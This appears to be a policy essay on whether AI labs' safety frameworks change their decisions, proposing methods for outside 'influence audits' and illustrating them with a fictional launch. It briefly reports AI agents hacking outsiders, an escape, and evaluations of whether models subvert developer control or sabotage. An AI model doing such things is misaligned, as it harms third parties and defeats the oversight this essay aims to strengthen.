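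The others were political. Anthropic had told Congress that a misconfiguration explained incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, and later walked that explanation back. It had said that "you can't do safety from second place". It had circulated the draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the dispute over that bill, which led to the exchange.

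Amodei answered with his own list. He said Anthropic had supported SB 53, filtered biology questions aggressively, delayed Mythos, clashed with the US Department of War, backed export controls and refused to sell to companies based in China. It had also published detailed reports and policy proposals, and given 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. He believed these sacrifices far outweighed Calvin's examples. He called the first four of Calvin's examples ordinary business, defended the two policy changes as necessary for flexibility, and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three better.

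Both lists are informative about the company, but neither can establish whether its commitments influence it, because Amodei and Calvin each chose their own examples. Suppose that in one year Anthropic made 200 decisions in which safety and profit conflicted. If it chose safety in only 10% of them, Amodei would still have 20 examples to choose from, and if it chose safety in 90%, Calvin would still have 20. Both lists could be compiled in either case, so a researcher would have to start from all 200 decisions or a random sample of them.

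Most of the items were also not required by any commitment. No policy obliged Anthropic to support SB 53 or to turn away Chinese customers, and the company denies that the RSP required it to restrict Mythos. The biological filters are the main exception. Calvin's list has the same limitation. The RSP does not forbid Anthropic from designing chips, so designing them does not show that the company ignores its commitments. The two policy changes show that Anthropic can loosen its rules, but not what it would have done if it had kept them.

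It is also hard to tell how much a company sacrificed. In his November essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to follow its mission. But he also writes that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Practices that attract the best researchers may make up for the losses they cause. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced several of them, sometimes in ways not obvious to the public. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats the point and adds that at other times the company does not do the right thing.

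### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework restricts the development of Critical models. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on Astra when it could not rule out that the model was Critical. This decision matched a written rule more closely than anything Anthropic did that year.

The Hugging Face break-in is a strong rival explanation. OpenAI cited it as part of the reason for pausing some of its training, and a company whose agents had just attacked another firm might have paused even without a framework. OpenAI's second pause, in September, also followed an escape. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, describes how the company would resume frontier training with stronger defences. OpenAI could have used the framework to decide which models to slow down and what to require before restarting them, even if it slowed down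 only because of the break-in. Drafts of the August plan from before the break-in, if there are any, would help to separate the framework's effect from the break-in's.

Companies with different rules also made similar choices about access to models that could aid cyberattacks. According to The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026), Google launched Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber for trusted defenders around the time OpenAI declared Astra Critical. Anthropic had been restricting its most capable cyber models to trusted partners since April. OpenAI's framework covers cyberattacks in detail and Anthropic's no longer covers them, yet both companies became more cautious as their models became better at hacking. The danger of cyberattacks, or pressure from governments and customers, may explain more of this caution than the wording of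 either framework.

In several other cases, a framework should have affected a launch but apparently did not. Critics said that OpenAI broke its own rules by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, and they made the same charge against Google over its updated Deep Think mode and xAI over its coding model. Each company replied that the rule did not apply or that it had already complied. Once a model is ready to launch, a company may find it easier to reinterpret a rule than to wait. Anthropic, by contrast, started building its ASL-3 filters well before it needed them. Commitments may therefore influence what companies prepare more than when they launch. But these cases are few and uneven, and outsiders are more likely to hear about a disputed launch than a quietly postponed one.

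A framework can also influence a launch without delaying it. Google eventually said that it had run further evaluations of Deep Think. If it ran them before the launch because its framework called for them, the framework changed what Google did. Google may instead have run them only after the Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked about the launch, in which case the group prompted them. The dates on the test results would show which happened, but Google has not published them.

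## How an outside audit could test influence

Most of the evidence that could settle these cases is in company records, such as minutes, messages and dated test results. Outsiders have begun to see some of these records, but usually for reasons other than checking whether commitments influenced decisions.

Suppose a policy requires a risk assessment before every launch, and a company assesses a model and then launches it. An auditor could examine three things:

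- **Procedure:** whether staff completed the assessment on time and the right people approved it.
- **Substance:** whether the assessment is sound.
- **Influence:** whether the company would have decided differently without the policy.

A company can do well on procedure and substance even if its policy has no influence. Its staff might follow every step and correctly conclude that the risk is low, while the company launches on a date the sales team picked a year earlier.

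### Reviews of procedure

In version 3.4 of its RSP, Anthropic promises to have a third party review, about once a year, whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The review will not cover "substantive outcomes". A reviewer could check, for example, whether the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved a Risk Report and sent it to the board, but not whether they should have approved it. The policy doesn't specify who can do the review or what they can see, and it doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing the result.

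*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* describes options for such a review. In the cheapest version, an accounting firm reads public statements and organisation charts, and the company acknowledges only that a review took place. In the most thorough version, an accounting firm and subject experts also read internal reports, interview staff and inspect technical systems every year. The company then delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

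A reviewer can also turn the framework into a list of controls and check them one by one. This works well for a promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, but for Anthropic's promise to "strongly consider" a pause, the reviewer could check only that someone had considered one.

The paper treats the soundness of a framework as a matter for a separate "adequacy review", which corresponds to an audit of substance.

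### Reviews of substance

Anthropic's policy has much more detailed terms for external reviews of its Risk Reports. Reviewers need experience in testing for dangerous capabilities. Neither their organisation nor the people who conduct the review can have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people cannot be related to, dating or living with anyone who works there. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewer.

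Reviewers receive an almost unredacted report, and Anthropic asks them to publish comments within 30 days, including on whether its redactions are reasonable. Apart from confidential information, they can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review.

These reviews are compulsory only if the Trust requests one, or if a report is heavily redacted and covers models past the automated research threshold. Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met that threshold, so the requirement could first apply to its next Risk Report, due by February 2027. The review may still come too late to affect the decisions in the report, because Anthropic can wait until its executives have approved the report before sending it to reviewers. The company says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report.

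METR has been reviewing Anthropic's reports since 2025 without any such requirement. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read drafts with and without redactions, received written answers and interviewed key employees. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, then reviewed a revised version, and published both reviews with an account of how they differed. In a review that May, METR criticised the staff survey Anthropic had relied on. Anthropic revised its reports during these reviews, but METR did not examine whether the company would have launched the models anyway.

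Some reviews had tighter limits. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. But if Anthropic had vetoed the review, the public might never have heard of it, so published reviews alone can't show how often companies veto them.

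### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Part of their role was to "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", according to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started, and also named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave the METR team equipment and workspace but can require some redactions.

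Those redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much non-public data. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping its rivals move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

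OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

- Apollo Research will test whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will review the company's internal alignment tests.
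- Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers to monitor training.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), though he welcomes the choice of partners.

Google and Meta have also accepted some outside scrutiny. Along with Anthropic and OpenAI, they gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers risks from companies' internal use of AI.

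| Arrangement | Kind of audit | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual review under the RSP | Procedure | Not specified | No promise to publish |
| External review of Risk Reports under the RSP | Substance | Almost unredacted report, with some follow-up questions | Reviewer publishes, without confidential information |
| METR's review of the misalignment section | Substance | Internal report only | Anthropic could veto or redact |
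| METR inside Anthropic | Substance, and in principle procedure | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic can redact, and METR can disclose that it did |
| Apollo Research inside OpenAI, four months | Substance | Selected models, data, monitoring records and staff | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce inside OpenAI, six weeks | Substance | On-site review of alignment tests | Findings for the company and the public |

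None of these arrangements includes a test of influence. The evaluators inside the companies are well placed to attempt one, because they could follow a decision as it happens. But even with access to models and training data, they may not be able to see the minutes of a launch meeting. Executives might also be more careful when evaluators are present, in which case the evaluators' presence, rather than the policy, would have changed the decision.

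Evaluators disagree about what they should investigate. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. Cotra, who works at METR, objects in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims are too imprecise to verify, and would have evaluators investigate the main questions about risk and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Claims about influence can at least be precise. For example, "Our policy delayed this launch by four weeks" is either true or false, even though nobody can directly observe what would have happened without the policy.

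### Six methods for an influence audit

An auditor could combine several methods. Some come from existing research or audit practice, and others are suggestions that a company would need to try out first.

| Method | What it could reveal | Cost | How a company could defeat it | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated records of options considered and rejected | Whether a riskier option had real support | An hour or two per decision, and some legal exposure | List reckless options that nobody wanted | Suggestion |
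| Predictions made before test results arrive | What staff expect with and without the policy | Under an hour per person | Coach the staff, or show them the results first | Suggestion, modelled on preregistered experiments |
| Interviews with people who lost the argument | Whether the policy overruled them | Several days per decision | Choose the interviewees, or punish candour | Interviews are standard, but seeking out the losers is a suggestion |
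| Comparison of drafts | When the policy entered the reasoning | Low if old versions survive | Settle the matter by phone before anyone writes | Suggestion, building on METR's comparisons of report versions |
| Staff surveys | How the policy affects ordinary decisions | Moderate | Tell staff which answers the company wants | Survey experiments are standard, but this use is a suggestion |
| Comparison of similar decisions inside and outside the policy's scope | Whether caution depends on the text | High, because it needs records of many decisions | Put only the models it already treats carefully in scope | Research on regulation and industry codes |

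The first two methods must start before the decision. Before a launch meeting, someone would list each option, its supporters and their reasons, and send the list to the auditor that day. The auditor could test whether an option was genuine by checking whether anyone had prepared for it. If the company had booked servers and drafted a press release for a launch that its policy then blocked, the launch was probably a real plan.

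For the prediction method, suppose 20 employees estimate the chance that a model will launch on schedule. On average, they put it at 90% if a safety test raises no alarm, 30% if it does, and 55% if it does but the company has suspended its policy. So they expect the alarm alone to lower the chance by 35 percentage points and the policy to lower it by another 25. Over many launches, an auditor could check the first two estimates against what happened, but not the third. The employees would at least have made the third estimate before they knew which answer would make the company look good.

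The best witnesses are executives who wanted to launch a model but were overruled, because they have little reason to give the policy credit. The auditor should also interview safety staff who argued unsuccessfully that the policy forbade a launch, since they can explain how the company got around it. The auditor, not the company, should choose the interviewees from attendance lists. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* warns that employees may censor themselves, but cites research in which employees told reviewers about problems they had not shared with senior management.

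Dated drafts can show when a safety policy entered a decision. If the first draft of a memo recommends a launch and a later draft cites the policy and recommends waiting, the policy may have changed the recommendation. If the policy first appears in the press release, the company probably used it to explain a decision it had already made. At Anthropic, an auditor could start with the internal critiques staff write of each Risk Report.

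Asking employees directly whether the policy influences them works badly, because everyone knows the expected answer. A better approach would be for auditors to give staff a realistic launch dilemma, telling a random half that the policy covers the risk and the other half that it doesn't. If 100 employees took part, and 70% of the first half recommended a delay compared with 45% of the second, the estimated influence would be 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 19 points either way. With 16 employees, the number that Anthropic surveyed about Claude Opus 4.6, the margin would be about 47 points, which is too wide to be useful. Even a large survey would show only what employees say they would do.

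For the last method, the auditor needs similar decisions, only some of which the policy covers. Anthropic's policy might provide them, because it requires Risk Reports to cover any internal model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. An auditor could compare how carefully Anthropic tests and monitors models that only just meet that description with how it treats models that do similar research under light human supervision. If it treats both groups the same way, the requirement probably isn't what makes it careful. Only close cases are informative, because a sensible company would watch its most autonomous models more closely under any policy.

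### A fictional launch

Suppose a company called Brackwell has a framework that forbids it to release a model while its testers know of a reliable jailbreak for questions about biological weapons. Brackwell plans to release a model on 3 March. On 20 February its testers find such a jailbreak, and on 24 February its executives postpone the launch. The model comes out 28 days late, on 31 March, with a repaired filter, and Brackwell announces that its framework caused the delay.

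The rule is specific enough that independent readers would agree it applied, so Brackwell complied. To test influence, the auditor first lists other explanations. Brackwell may not have had enough servers. A large customer may have demanded the repair. Or the executives may have found the jailbreak alarming enough to wait even without a rule. The auditor then requests:

- every dated version of the launch schedule, and the delivery records for servers
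- the options memo for the meeting on 24 February, with its drafts and the minutes
- messages between the people who attended, from 20 to 28 February
- correspondence with the largest customers about the launch
- predictions that staff made before the test
- records of earlier jailbreaks that the framework did not cover.

According to the delivery records, Brackwell could not have served the model to customers before 17 March. The launch would therefore have been 14 days late even without the framework, which can account for at most the other 14 days.

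No customer knew about the jailbreak, which rules out the second explanation. The third is harder to rule out. The first draft of the options memo recommended launching with extra monitoring as soon as the servers arrived and repairing the filter later, and the head of product supported this. After the meeting, she wrote to a colleague that she had lost because the rule did not allow it, and she repeats this in an interview. Most staff had predicted that, without a rule, Brackwell would launch despite a jailbreak.

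The auditor also finds that Brackwell launched another model on time eight months earlier, despite an equally reliable jailbreak for questions about credit card fraud, which the framework does not cover. This is weak evidence, because fraud is much less dangerous than biological weapons and the executives could have treated the two differently even without a rule. The draft memo is stronger evidence, because the staff who wrote it knew about the weapons jailbreak and still recommended a launch. The executives might have rejected that recommendation anyway, but the message suggests that the rule was their reason.

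The auditor concludes that the framework probably delayed the launch by about two weeks, not the four that Brackwell implied. Other records would have supported other conclusions:

| If the records had shown | The auditor would conclude |
|---|---|
| The servers arrived only on 31 March | The framework did not cause the delay, though it may have caused the repair |
| The first draft recommended waiting and did not mention the rule | Brackwell would probably have waited anyway |
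| The rule first appeared in a draft of the press release | Brackwell cited the framework, but it probably had no influence |
| A customer contract and the rule each required the repair | Neither made a difference alone, but the framework was a useful backup |
| Staff redefined "reliable" on 23 February, and the model launched as soon as the servers arrived | The rule was inconvenient enough to evade, and it did not prevent the launch |
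| Messages from that week were missing | The evidence is insufficient, and the report should disclose the gap |

### Objections

Companies will object that an influence audit exposes confidential information. The auditor would need few technical secrets, but meeting minutes in which executives argue for a risky launch could embarrass a company or help someone sue it.

OpenAI's current terms would make such an audit very difficult. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction is modest for an evaluator who can test the model herself, but it would be severe for an influence auditor, because an employee's account may be the only evidence of why an executive changed her mind. If OpenAI refuses an attestation, Apollo can at least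 report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

An influence auditor could publish her conclusion, the kinds of evidence behind it, and a list of what she could not see or disclose, much as METR did in November. But Cotra argues that outsiders need to see the underlying evidence to judge whether evaluators are competent and tough enough. Readers of an influence audit would have to trust the auditor more.

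Security is a smaller problem. The compliance review paper cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, but an influence auditor doesn't need access to model weights and could read most of the documents in a supervised room.

A more serious objection is that staff who expect an audit will write their records for the auditor. They might praise the policy in the minutes but settle their disagreements in unrecorded conversations. Auditors can reduce this problem by relying on records that people keep for other reasons, such as server orders, contracts and launch schedules. They can also pick a random sample of decisions to examine after the company has made them. Suppose a company made 40 relevant decisions in a year and doctored the records of five. An auditor who picked ten at random would have a 78% chance of including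 at least one of the five, though she might not notice the doctoring.

Reviewers may also depend on the company. Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives them. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. METR is funded by donations and publishes its conflict-of-interest policy, but AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

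METR has criticised Anthropic in public despite these ties. An influence audit would be a harder test of independence, because the auditor might have to report that a company's best-known policy had never changed a decision, and the company could then end her access. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which should help with personal conflicts of interest but do not stop the company from ending an assessment. A law could prevent this by giving evaluators a right of access, which would be much harder for a company to withdraw. Amodei has proposed making embedded evaluators one of five elements of federal AI legislation.

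The last objection is that an influence audit could reward visible conflict over good judgement. If the auditor counted blocked launches, a company that proposed and blocked ten reckless launches would look better than one that proposed none. Managers might also stage disagreements. A company with very careful leaders could get a result of "no influence" because it would have made the same safe decisions without a policy.

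The result of an influence audit is more useful alongside an audit of substance, and it should not be a grade. If a company's decisions are sound but its policy has not influenced them, its safety depends on the judgement of its current leaders, and outsiders should worry about what happens when those leaders change. A company whose policy has changed many decisions but whose safeguards are still poor needs better rules, because it already follows the ones it has.
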